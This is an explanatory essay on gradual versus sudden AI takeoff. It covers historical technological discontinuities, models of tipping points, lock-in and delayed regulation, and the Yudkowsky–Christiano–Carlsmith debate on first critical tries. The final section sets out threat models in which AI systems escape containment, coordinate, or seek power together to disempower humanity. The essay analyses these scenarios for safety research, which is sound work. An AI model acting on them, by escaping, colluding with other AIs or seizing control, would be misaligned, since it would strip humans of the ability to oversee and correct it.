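# Decisive choices in a gradual AI takeoff

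## What separates a jump in capability from a choice that cannot be undone?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to abilities far beyond it. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how long it would last and whether abilities would improve steadily or jump. The answers affect how much warning people would get and how many chances they would have to correct a mistake.

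A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above what the earlier trend predicted. An irreversible choice is one that people cannot take back, or could take back only through sacrifices that nobody is likely to accept. Either can happen without the other. For example, a government can sign away an option in a year when no technology has changed much. Many people conflate the two when they expect that, if AI improves smoothly, no single moment can settle how things turn out because there will always be a later chance to correct earlier mistakes.

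### Continuous, slow and gradual

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, proposed a widely used definition of slow takeoff. Under this definition, the world economy will double over some full four-year period before it doubles in any single year, and an eight-year doubling will likewise come before a two-year one. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online exchange between Christiano and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes the definition.

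World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year, as Scott Alexander notes in his summary of the dispute, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. Christiano therefore predicts that the world economy will spend four years growing at about 19% a year, a rate no large economy has sustained, before it reaches anything more extreme. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

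A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition without lasting decades. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on how AI may develop, describes an older scheme from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. If output doubled over four years and then doubled again in the fifth, Christiano would call the takeoff slow and Bostrom would call it moderate.

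Calling a smooth takeoff "slow" has caused a good deal of confusion, as Raemon complained in the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. In a smooth takeoff, people use each generation of AI to help build the next, so the feedback starts early, while in a sharp one nobody applies AI seriously to AI research until near the end. Raemon therefore weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time on average.

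"Continuous", "slow" and "gradual" describe different things. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only somewhat better than the one before. A slow takeoff spreads over years, and AI has large effects on the world before the most powerful systems exist. A gradual change, as people use the term for history, reaches society through so many small contributions that nobody could name the day on which it happened. Writers on AI often use these words interchangeably, which makes evidence for small steps seem like evidence for ample time and for the absence of any turning point.

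AI capability can easily grow without a jump and still lead to a choice that cannot be undone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, Alexander writes that the face of Mount Everest has no cliffs if one looks a millimetre at a time, but it is still a bad place to ski. In Davidson's model, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Every step is continuous, yet the whole process fits within one term of many governments.

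Continuous progress in AI can also cause an abrupt change in the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows this by dividing output into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary economy is worth 100 units and grows 3% a year, while an AI sector worth 0.1 unit steadily grows tenfold every year. Total output is about 104 after one year, 116 after two, 209 after three and 1,113 after four. The first twelve months in which output doubles begin just after the end of the second year, when the economy is only a fifth larger than at the start. No four-year doubling has come before it, so by Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate. World output is a convenient measure of when AI's effects arrive, but it can fail to show that AI itself improved smoothly.

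### How often technologies have jumped

If technologies usually improve smoothly, that is some reason to expect AI to do the same. The fullest attempt to check whether they do is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until April 2020). It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate were gained at once. For example, if a trend stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new invention that reaches 800 adds 200 units. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the invention counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

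AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It called a discontinuity "robust" if, in its subjective judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation. Across 38 trends, it found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, from 63 separate events. Ten of those events produced large, robust jumps, and 12 of the trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers had sought out trends likely to contain jumps, so they offer these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

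The ten cases in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) are the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German artillery piece of the First World War), the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor. Nuclear weapons stand out most. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure.

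Steady improvement in a technology can produce a sudden jump in a record, as two cases show. Aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range after 1903. The Wright brothers' first machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners would reach by about 1909, so an aeroplane that could cross the Atlantic at that speed would have been only some six years ahead of the ships. No early aeroplane had the range. The first one that did, in 1919, crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of incremental improvement showed up in the transatlantic speed record all at once. Missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. A ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean, so its first crossing was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone who watched the trend in rocket speed could have forecast the jump.

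The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve the analyst draws through the earlier points. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of one that accelerates towards a limit. British warships had been growing in the second way.

The study found little evidence of such jumps in AI. Neither AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the modern interest in neural networks, nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 was ten years ahead of its trend, though the trend for AlexNet rested on only two years of competition results. This is weak evidence for forecasting systems built after the researchers stopped updating the page.

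Choices and discontinuities are barely related in this record. Grace thinks the financier Cyrus Field's persistence may have moved the date of fast transatlantic messages by years, yet his efforts had little effect on the size of the jump. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's decision to build the *Great Eastern* produced an enormous leap in ship size but had very little other effect. The ship lost money, its owners sold it, and on many measures no one built a bigger one for about forty years.

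### How smooth AI progress looks in 2026

The best evidence for smooth progress comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI builds by combining results from many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The best score reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts the new OpenAI flagship at 167. The rise from 150 to 167 works out to about 16 points a year, close to the 15 a year that Epoch AI had measured since April 2024. Before April 2024, the index grew a little over half as fast. The change was therefore in the rate of growth. Grace found the same pattern in several historical cases, where an apparent jump turned out to be the start of a new rate of growth.

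METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, both developed by Anthropic. It put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, against about 196 over the whole series since 2019. This too looks like accelerating progress without a sudden jump. But in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR placed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A jump beyond 16 hours would therefore look much the same on the chart as steady progress.

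The results are entirely different on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, as revised in April) that the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In July it reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software wrapped around the model, and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

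Those six months cover much of the period in which the Epoch index rose at its usual rate. Both readings can be right. A score from 0 to 100 on a set of hard puzzles stays near zero while ability is too low to solve many of them, climbs quickly once ability is high enough, and then cannot rise past 100. Averaging over many tests smooths out these rapid rises. AI Impacts' method cannot settle the question either, because it counts years from an earlier trend, and a series that starts in March 2026 has none. "AI progress is smooth" is a fair description of the broad averages but not of particular abilities, and a given danger may depend on a particular ability.

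### When a choice is decisive

A decision point is a period in which identifiable people can choose between courses that lead to very different outcomes. For such a period to be decisive, in the sense that worries people about AI, it has to pass three tests:

1. The choice is open. Somebody has the power to take either course. They need not know how much depends on it.
2. The choice changes the outcome a great deal, after allowing for what everyone else would do in response.
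3. The choice is costly to undo, for the people who would have to undo it.

Each test is a matter of degree. Reversing a choice can take anything from a morning's work to more than anyone can do, depending on how many people must cooperate. A company can switch off its own servers, but withdrawing a program that a thousand strangers have copied would require all of them to delete it. The test of whether a choice changed the outcome is hard to apply because it requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. If a rival would have done the same thing a month later, a decision that looked momentous may only have brought the outcome forward by a month.

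None of the tests mentions the shape of the capability curve. Crossing the two gives four combinations, and each has a plausible occupant.

| | Choice easy to reverse | Choice hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability grows smoothly** | A company offers a slightly better model on its own servers and withdraws it when faults appear | A company publishes the weights of a slightly better model, and strangers keep copies |
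| **Capability jumps** | Brunel builds the *Great Eastern*; its owners sell it and other builders carry on with smaller ships | The United States builds and uses the atomic bomb |

The weights in the upper right cell are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The bomb belongs in the lower right cell because a state can dismantle its warheads, as South Africa did, but cannot erase other states' knowledge that such weapons work.

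The table shows that smooth growth and irreversible choices can coexist, which refutes a crude version of the assumption. It doesn't show that the choice in the upper right cell is decisive. If the published model is only slightly better than others already in circulation, its release may be impossible to undo and still make little difference. Smooth growth doesn't make a decision easier to reverse, but it may reduce the effect of any one decision, because competitors with nearly equal systems are ready to make the same decision themselves.

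The extreme case of a consequential outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for one actor, human or AI, having enough superiority to take control of the world if it tried. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a sudden takeoff would be sufficient but not necessary for such an advantage.

### The claim that smooth growth leaves no decisive moment

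The strict version of the claim is that if AI capability grows continuously, no decision point in the takeoff passes all three tests. The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to this view. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he expected the AI revolution to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over a long time. In Alexander's paraphrase, the world changes but there is "no single moment" at which industrialisation happened. Alexander describes the politics of a slow takeoff similarly. People would have many opportunities to affect the outcome, but apart from a few large governments and companies, no single actor would matter as much as ordinary competition, and there would be "no real locus of control".

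Christiano gave a reason in a 2018 essay, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*. He argued that in a slow takeoff other actors will already have AI nearly as good as the leader's, so a group that greatly restricts how it uses its own system will be unable to take any "pivotal action". This is narrower than the strict claim, because it concerns one cautious group acting alone and leaves open what a government or an alliance might decide. The wiki's compiler doubts even the narrower claim, because progress might be smooth until AI nears human generality and abrupt after that.

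The Global Priorities Project argued more modestly that worlds with several comparable AI powers, which it associates with slower takeoffs, are less sensitive to any single point of failure in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a person across most intellectual work. It did not think such worlds would clearly be better overall. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI's strategy assumes that the safest course is for AGI to arrive soon and for the takeoff after it to be slow and continuous. Even if that is right, some choices along the way could still be irrevocable.

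Others hold the opposite view. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, has a plot that splits at one committee's decision. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, fits neither camp. In remarks also quoted by Issawiki, he says it is extremely implausible that humanity would encounter high-level AI before encountering AI that a skilled, well-funded group of people could use to decisive effect. On his view, the dangerous choices begin during the smooth part of the curve, while people are still making them.

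## How can steady growth lead to a point where choices stop working?

Drexler's remark leaves open how smooth growth could leave people without choices they once had. Mathematicians, ecologists and economists have studied versions of this question for decades, mostly for ecosystems, competing machines and undeveloped land. Four of their answers are simple enough to work through with numbers: tipping points, increasing returns, irreversible commitments, and corrections that take too long. Some of these produce a date after which a choice is no longer available, though the outcome may have become likely well before then.

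### Tipping points

At a tipping point, a small increase in some outside pressure produces a large change, and easing the pressure again does not reverse it. A standard example is the equation

dx/dt = r + x − x³

where x is the state of a system, dx/dt is the speed at which x changes, and r is the outside pressure. The system rests wherever the right-hand side equals zero. With r at zero there are three such places: −1, 0 and 1. A system at −1 or 1 drifts back after a small push. A system at 0 is like a ball on top of a hill, and any push sends it down to one side or the other.

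Suppose the system starts in the low state, at x = −1, and the pressure r rises from 0 in steps of 0.01, with x settling after each step. The first 38 steps move x to about −0.63, and the 39th moves it to about 1.16. This happens because the low state vanishes when r passes 0.385. At that value x has reached about −0.58, and the nearest remaining resting place is at about 1.15. Lowering r to 0.38 doesn't bring x back down, because the high state exists there too. Even at r = 0, x stays at 1. It drops back only once r falls below −0.385.

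In an AI version, r might stand for how cheap and capable AI is, and x for how much a profession relies on it. Firms keep training people to do the work without AI as long as enough employers want that skill. As AI gets cheaper, the skilled group shrinks slowly at first. Once it falls below some size, the training courses close, and the group does not recover even if AI later becomes somewhat more expensive.

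Although the threshold at r = 0.385 is exact, people lose the ability to reverse the change only some time after r crosses it. Suppose r goes from 0.38 to 0.39 and stays there. At first x moves slowly away from the old state, and it takes about 25 units of time to reach zero. (With r at zero, x recovers from most of a small push in one unit.) If someone returns r to 0.38 while x is still below about −0.52, the low state reappears and x goes back to it. This works for 16 or 17 units after r crosses the threshold, while cutting r straight to zero works for the full 25. The point of no return therefore depends on how far people can cut r, and x looks almost normal for much of the time they have left to act.

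Random shocks also make the tipping date uncertain, because they can tip the system before the pressure reaches the threshold. When r is zero, a sudden push must move x by a full unit, from −1 past 0, to tip the system. When r is 0.38, a push of about 0.11 is enough.

Ecologists have looked for slowing recovery, which they call critical slowing down, as a warning of an abrupt shift. In the equation, the rate at which x returns after a small push falls from 2 at the start to about 0.19 at r = 0.38. The warning is imperfect because recovery also slows in systems that are becoming more sensitive to disturbance without any abrupt shift ahead (Kefi et al., 2013). Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, write only that researchers can sometimes estimate growing fragility in this way. For AI, an analyst would need a record of shocks and recoveries, such as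 how quickly hospitals or banks resumed work by hand after successive AI outages.

The equation is the weakest part of the analogy. Nobody has measured such an equation for any part of AI adoption, and the cubic term is there because it yields two stable states, so applying the equation to AI assumes the jump. In the equation, the pressure r also rises regardless of what happens to x, whereas real firms and governments would notice some of the change and respond. People rarely unlearn a technology, so in practice the only ways to lower r may be to raise the price of AI or restrict its use.

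### Increasing returns

A choice can also become hard to change without any outside pressure. This can happen through increasing returns, where each person who adopts something makes it more attractive to the next, as when typists learn the keyboard that most offices already own.

The simplest model, called a Pólya urn, starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The colours represent two rival technologies, and each new ball is one more adoption. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general form, in which the chance of adding a colour can depend in any way on its share. It credits the economist W. Brian Arthur and two colleagues with finding this form independently in 1983.

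The share of red balls always settles, but nobody can predict where. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) shows that if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. From a later mixture, the final share follows a Beta distribution, a flat or bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on how many balls of each colour the urn holds. With n balls of each colour, the standard deviation, which measures how much the final share would vary across many such urns, is 1/(2√(2n + 1)).

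| Balls in the urn, evenly split | Standard deviation of the final share | How far the next draw moves the expected final share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.167 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.038 |
| 102 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Early draws matter much more than late ones, but even if the first draw is red, red ends with the majority only three times in four. Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that the order of the draws doesn't affect the urn's contents. Three reds and a black leave the urn in the same condition whether the black came first or last. A historian could say that the outcome was largely settled by the hundredth draw, but could not identify a single draw that settled it.

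It may be impossible even to tell whether the early draws mattered. Mailler describes a second procedure, in which you pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, make a coin that lands red with that probability, and toss it to choose each ball. This produces exactly the same pattern of results as the urn, so somebody who watched a single run could not tell which procedure was used, even though chance draws shape the outcome in the urn and the coin's bias is fixed before the first toss. If one way of building AI comes to dominate, observers will likewise not be able to tell from the record of its spread whether it won by luck or because it was better all along.

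*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) derives a true cut-off in another model. Technologies A and B compete for users who arrive one at a time, in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose, for illustration, that this preference is worth 10 points and that each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. While neither technology leads by more than ten users, each newcomer picks the one they prefer, so the lead moves up or down at random. Once A leads by eleven, even people who prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow.

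This lock-in happens after 121 adoptions on average, and afterwards one could identify the user whose choice triggered it. But that user had no more influence than the others. When A leads by d users, its chance of winning is (d + 11)/22, so each adoption up to lock-in changes that chance by about 4.5 percentage points. A first adoption of A raises its chance from 50% to about 55%, and the adoption that locks A in raises it from about 95% to 100%.

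After lock-in, a remedy gets more expensive as the lead grows. At a lead of eleven, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would persuade the people who prefer B to choose it again. After a hundred more users, the subsidy must exceed 101 points. Arthur concluded that small subsidies or taxes stop working after lock-in, while a very large subsidy may drive out the leader and lock in its rival. Political scientists use the same idea to explain why some institutions last so long.

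Some economists define lock-in more narrowly. A sceptical account on FindLaw reserves the word for cases in which people are stuck with something inferior even though they know of a better alternative and could switch at little cost. This excludes a course that is merely expensive to leave, but whether people can still change course depends on the cost of leaving.

To keep his model simple, Arthur left out several things that matter for AI. His users must choose without waiting, ignore what later users will do, and face no seller who sets prices or plans against a competitor. AI companies do set prices and watch one another closely, and a customer can wait for the next model. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share the market if the gains from wider use level off.

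Imitation could also undo lock-in. In one of Mailler's examples, drawing a black ball adds two black balls and one red, while drawing a red ball adds three black and two red. Success for either colour then helps both, and the red share ends near 37% whether the urn starts with one ball of each colour or with a million reds and one black. If AI companies quickly copy one another's methods, their competition may be closer to this urn than to Pólya's. Page cautions that history also makes no difference in the opposite case, where one option has much stronger increasing returns than the other and so wins every time.

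### Commitments under uncertainty

Tipping and increasing returns can close an option without anyone intending it. People also close options deliberately, for example when they pay for a building that has only one use. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers natural land that an owner can develop now or later but cannot restore afterwards. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment analyses a firm that must sink money into a factory before it knows what its product will sell for. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proves that the two analyses have the same form.

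Take a choice over two periods, again with invented numbers. Committing pays 10 now. In the next period it pays either 30 or −50, with equal chance, and everybody learns which at the start of that period. There are three cases to compare:

- Commit now, with no way back: 10 + ½ × 30 − ½ × 50 = 0.
- Wait, and commit later only if the news is good: ½ × 30 = 15.
- Commit now, with the right to withdraw if the news is bad: 10 + ½ × 30 = 25.

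The ability to undo the commitment is worth 25. If nobody can undo it, waiting is better than committing by 15. An analyst who replaced the uncertain future with its average, −10, would miss this, because committing would seem to be worth 10 − 10 = 0, the same as never committing. Economists call the missing 15 the option value.

Waiting has this value only because people learn something while they wait, as Fisher stresses, and the value depends on how reliable that information is. A forecast that is right 80% of the time makes waiting worth 7 here. A forecast that is right less than 62.5% of the time is useless, because the commitment would lose money on average even after a favourable forecast. Anyone who argues for delaying an AI decision on these grounds needs to say what people would learn during the delay.

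Suppose the immediate payoff of 10 grows by 20% a year and nothing else changes. Waiting is better until the payoff passes 25, which takes about five years. After that, committing is better, even though nobody can undo it. The best decision therefore changes on a particular date, although the payoff grows smoothly. Irreversibility lowers the value of acting, but the remaining benefits may be large enough to outweigh that, contrary to a common misreading of the theory. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

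Of the four mechanisms, this one has the clearest date, which is the day somebody signs the contract or spends the money. Whether that day settles anything important for the world depends on what others would have done, and the model fits AI badly here because it has only one decision-maker. Suppose that while a careful company waits, a rival commits with probability q. If the rival commits, it takes the gain when the news is good, and the careful company suffers the loss of 50 along with everybody else when the news is bad. Waiting is then worth 15 − 40q, which is better than committing only if q is below 37.5%. A company that thinks its rival is likely to go ahead may commit for that reason alone, and so may the rival, even though both would do better if they could agree to wait.

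The calculation also assumes that people learn the news without doing anything. Fisher and Hanemann consider the alternative, in which people learn a project's consequences only by starting it, and agree that this strengthens the case for doing some of it. In the example above, suppose that waiting teaches nothing but committing a tenth of the project reveals everything. The small trial pays 1 now, then either 30 in total, once the owner expands it, or −5. On average it is worth 13.5, compared with zero for either waiting or committing fully. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that adopt AI. A pilot leaves the main decision open, as waiting does, but it also teaches the company about its own use of AI.

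How much this helps depends on how large a trial must be for people to learn from it, and on whether a tenth of the project can do only a tenth of the damage. If learning requires half of the project, the trial is worth 7.5 instead of 13.5. The damage is limited in this way when a company tries out software in one office, but it may not be for an AI system whose worst failures would spread beyond the trial.

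### Corrections that arrive too late

Even people who know what to correct need time to do it. Suppose a worrying quantity doubles every four months and lawmakers take two years to pass and apply a rule. The quantity will be 64 times as large when the rule takes effect. If it doubles every seven months, it will grow about 11-fold in that time. At the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated for AI task lengths, it would grow nearly 300-fold.

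Growth compounds during a delay, so shortening the delay helps a great deal. With a doubling every four months, growth is 8-fold if lawmakers finish in one year and 64-fold if they take two.

Steady growth also sets a deadline, after which it is too late to start. Suppose everyone agrees that the quantity must never exceed 64 times its present level, and lawmakers need two years to act. If the quantity doubles every four months, it reaches the limit in two years, so lawmakers have to begin today, when it is still at one sixty-fourth of the level anybody objects to. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches the limit in three and a half years, and they can wait 18 months. The deadline can be calculated in principle, but a modest disagreement about the growth rate moves it by a year and a half.

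People could avoid the deadline by starting early, but early on they know little about what to correct. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer while it is new, but hardly anyone can foresee its harms then. By the time the harms are plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma links the growth of a technology to the growth of knowledge about it, and another small calculation shows the effect.

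Suppose the right correction would bring a benefit of 100 and the wrong one a loss of 100. Regulators start by guessing and are wrong half the time. Each year of experience halves their error rate, to 25% after one year and 12.5% after two. Any correction, right or wrong, also brings a separate loss, which starts at 1 and doubles every four months. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, because the gains and losses from guessing cancel out, leaving only the separate loss. Acting after a year is worth 42, and acting after 16 months about 44. After two years the value is down to 11, and about a month later it drops below zero. From then on, a correction does more harm than good on average, even though the regulators know far more than they did at the start.

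Both curves here are smooth, but together they produce a window for action that opens and then closes. Acting at 12 months or at 18 gives almost the same result, but the window closes abruptly because costs that double every four months soon exceed any benefit. If costs double every seven months instead, the window stays open for almost four years. The balance between learning and entrenchment therefore depends heavily on the speed of growth, which is one reason why a continuous takeoff and a slow takeoff have different consequences for policy.

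These sums leave out much of what regulators can do. A legislature can pass a rule in advance that takes effect when a measured quantity crosses a limit, or give an agency the power to act within weeks, rather than waiting for harm and then starting a two-year process. AI could also speed up the drafting of rules and the investigation of harms, although it cannot do much to shorten the time legislators need to reach agreement.

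A model that can complete tasks 64 times as long is not obviously 64 times as dangerous. The number of people harmed may grow more slowly than ability, or stay near zero and then rise all at once. Exponential growth also usually slows eventually, so a limit that seems two years away may never be reached. On the other hand, the cost of correction in the Collingridge example rises at a fixed rate, whereas in politics the companies and workers who depend on a technology can organise to defend it. A regulator who waits would face a larger industry and a better-prepared opposition.

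## Does slow growth remove the moment when AI systems could first take control?

Regulators who miss Collingridge's window can still change course, but the costs outweigh the benefits. Some AI researchers fear a failure after which nobody could change course at all. If alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue their makers' aims, failed in a powerful enough system, that system could stop people from switching it off or trying again.

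In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that alignment is far harder than ordinary engineering because people have to get it right on the "first critical try". *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) quotes a passage in which he grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems that cannot kill them. Once they run a system that could kill everyone, however, they can no longer learn from the worst mistakes. He thought most of the danger came from having to succeed the first time. If humanity could go back four years after every disaster, he wrote, it would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

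This argument doesn't require a jump in capability. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerous system is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. The previous model might have come close to doing the same.

Christiano replied the same year, and his remarks came up again in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Christiano accused Yudkowsky of sliding between the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try and the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from failures before it. Christiano rejected the second claim because he expected experiments and trial and error to teach people a lot, much as they do in other research and development.

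Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to define "critical try". Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the drinker would learn nothing from a fatal poisoning, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, as engineers did when they landed astronauts on the Moon after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. A critical try is therefore alarming only if failure is reasonably likely, and much more so if people cannot learn enough beforehand. Even if a failure would be permanent, it may be unlikely, and people may be able to learn enough beforehand.

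In Carlsmith's account, the critical try comes the first time people depend on an AI system choosing not to take over, because they can no longer count on it being unable to.

### Four kinds of advantage

AI systems could reach that position in four ways, and Carlsmith treats each as a kind of decisive strategic advantage. He admits that this stretches the term, since some of the systems would have no common strategy.

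| Kind of advantage | Who could take control | What must then happen for disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from any other AI agent | That agent tries to take over |
| Coordination | A set of AI agents that are able to coordinate and would succeed if they did | All of them try, and they work together |
| Short-term correlation | A set of AI agents that would disempower nearly everyone if all of them sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | All of them seek power in harmful ways within that period |
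| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | All of them seek power in harmful ways at some time in that longer period |

Carlsmith thinks people can avoid a unilateral advantage and should try to. They would have to keep power widely spread, including power that runs on AI, and keep improving their defences, so that no single agent could ever take control. Carlsmith counts copies of one model as a single agent if they work towards the same outcome in the world, and he includes successors that the model trains to share its goals. A company that runs a million copies of one model might therefore create a unilateral advantage even if no copy could do much alone. Models from different companies count as separate agents, even if their goals happen to be alike.

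A coordination advantage is harder to avoid because people may need other AIs to protect them from a powerful AI. They may need superintelligent software to keep out a superintelligent hacker, or one AI to check another's work when people can't follow it. If the defending AIs joined forces with the system they were meant to restrain, people would have few ways left to stop them. Carlsmith thinks the world will probably come to depend on AI in this way if development continues without slowing.

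Even then, the AIs would have to coordinate. People could monitor or close the channels through which AI agents communicate. They could also rely more on AI tools that are not agents, on software whose behaviour they can verify, and on technologies that make defence easier than attack. Carlsmith thinks limiting coordination is a promising defence against systems somewhat above human ability, but difficult to maintain against highly superintelligent ones. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He expects several superintelligences to negotiate an arrangement that suits all of them, with no reason to spare humanity.

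A short-term correlation advantage doesn't require the agents to communicate. A war or a natural disaster could make seizing power attractive to many AI systems at once. One system's visible attempt could also prompt others to act, either to share in the gains or because they expect to be worse off once people catch the first one. Blocking communication between AIs would not prevent this, so Carlsmith thinks this advantage is harder to avoid than a coordination advantage. But a takeover of this kind also requires more of a coincidence, because enough systems must act at about the same time. If only a few did, people might regain control before the others acted.

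People have a better chance of avoiding a long-term correlation advantage because they have more time to notice and correct each case. If two AIs escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes. But if they fail to avoid this advantage, it is the more worrying of the two correlation types, because cases much further apart in time can still combine to cause disaster.

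An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of vulnerability differ. Suppose it takes a month to contain an escaped AI system, the world can contain three at once, and a system that has to wait its turn spreads beyond recovery. If ten escape in the same week, people lose control of seven, but they can easily contain ten that escape at regular intervals over a year. The world can contain at most 36 a year, though, so if 50 escape in a year, people will lose control of some however evenly the escapes are spaced. As companies deploy more AI systems, the world could move from the first kind of vulnerability to the second without any model being much better than the one before.

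### What a jump would change

Of the four, only the unilateral advantage depends much on a sudden jump. A single agent has to outgrow everything that might oppose it, which is much easier if it gains power quickly or starts far ahead. Carlsmith says this is a core reason why certain kinds of "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, are so frightening. But even a unilateral advantage doesn't strictly require a jump, as Sotala argued.

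The other three depend on how many capable agents exist, how much of the economy and the armed forces runs on them, and how quickly people can respond. Slow growth may even make them more likely. In the world Christiano expects, competitors have AI nearly as good as the leader's. This helps to prevent a unilateral advantage, but it also means there are many capable agents that could together hold one of the other kinds of advantage.

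A smooth takeoff might also have no definite first critical try. Carlsmith notes that the ability to take over is a matter of probability, so there may be a succession of AI systems, each a little more likely to succeed than the last. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and doubles with each generation, and a new generation arrives every four months. The first critical try would come with the fourth generation if the threshold is a 5% chance of success, but a year later, with the seventh, if success must be more likely than not.

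Slow growth blurs the moment when AI systems could first take control, but it doesn't reduce the danger. Somebody has to decide whether to run each new system, and every decision carries some risk of a permanent failure. Even if each risk is small, the total could be large.

### The dispute over what earlier systems can teach

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He argued that people can learn a great deal before their only attempt and still fail, and he gave three historical cases. He said critics kept wrongly taking "you only get one shot" to mean that experiments are useless.

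NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up for eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no ground test had reproduced those eleven months.

Engineers could correct errors in the Viking 1 lander after launch by sending it new software by radio. In 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, they sent an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later correction could reach the lander. This is the most useful of the three cases for judging plans that depend on fixing AI systems later, because the mistake itself prevented any further fixes.

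Yudkowsky answers the argument from gradual progress with a third case, the fall of France in 1940. German forces crossed the border continuously, one unit after another, but France had no time to learn from the first unit and rebuild its defences before the next arrived. This is again the problem of late corrections, but France faced a single opponent that was trying to outpace it.

The history is more complicated than the post suggests. One reader pointed out that France built the Maginot Line of fortifications partly to steer a German attack into the Low Countries. Another noted that Germany also had only one try at its invasion, and succeeded. We can't tell how hard a task is just from knowing that it allows only one attempt.

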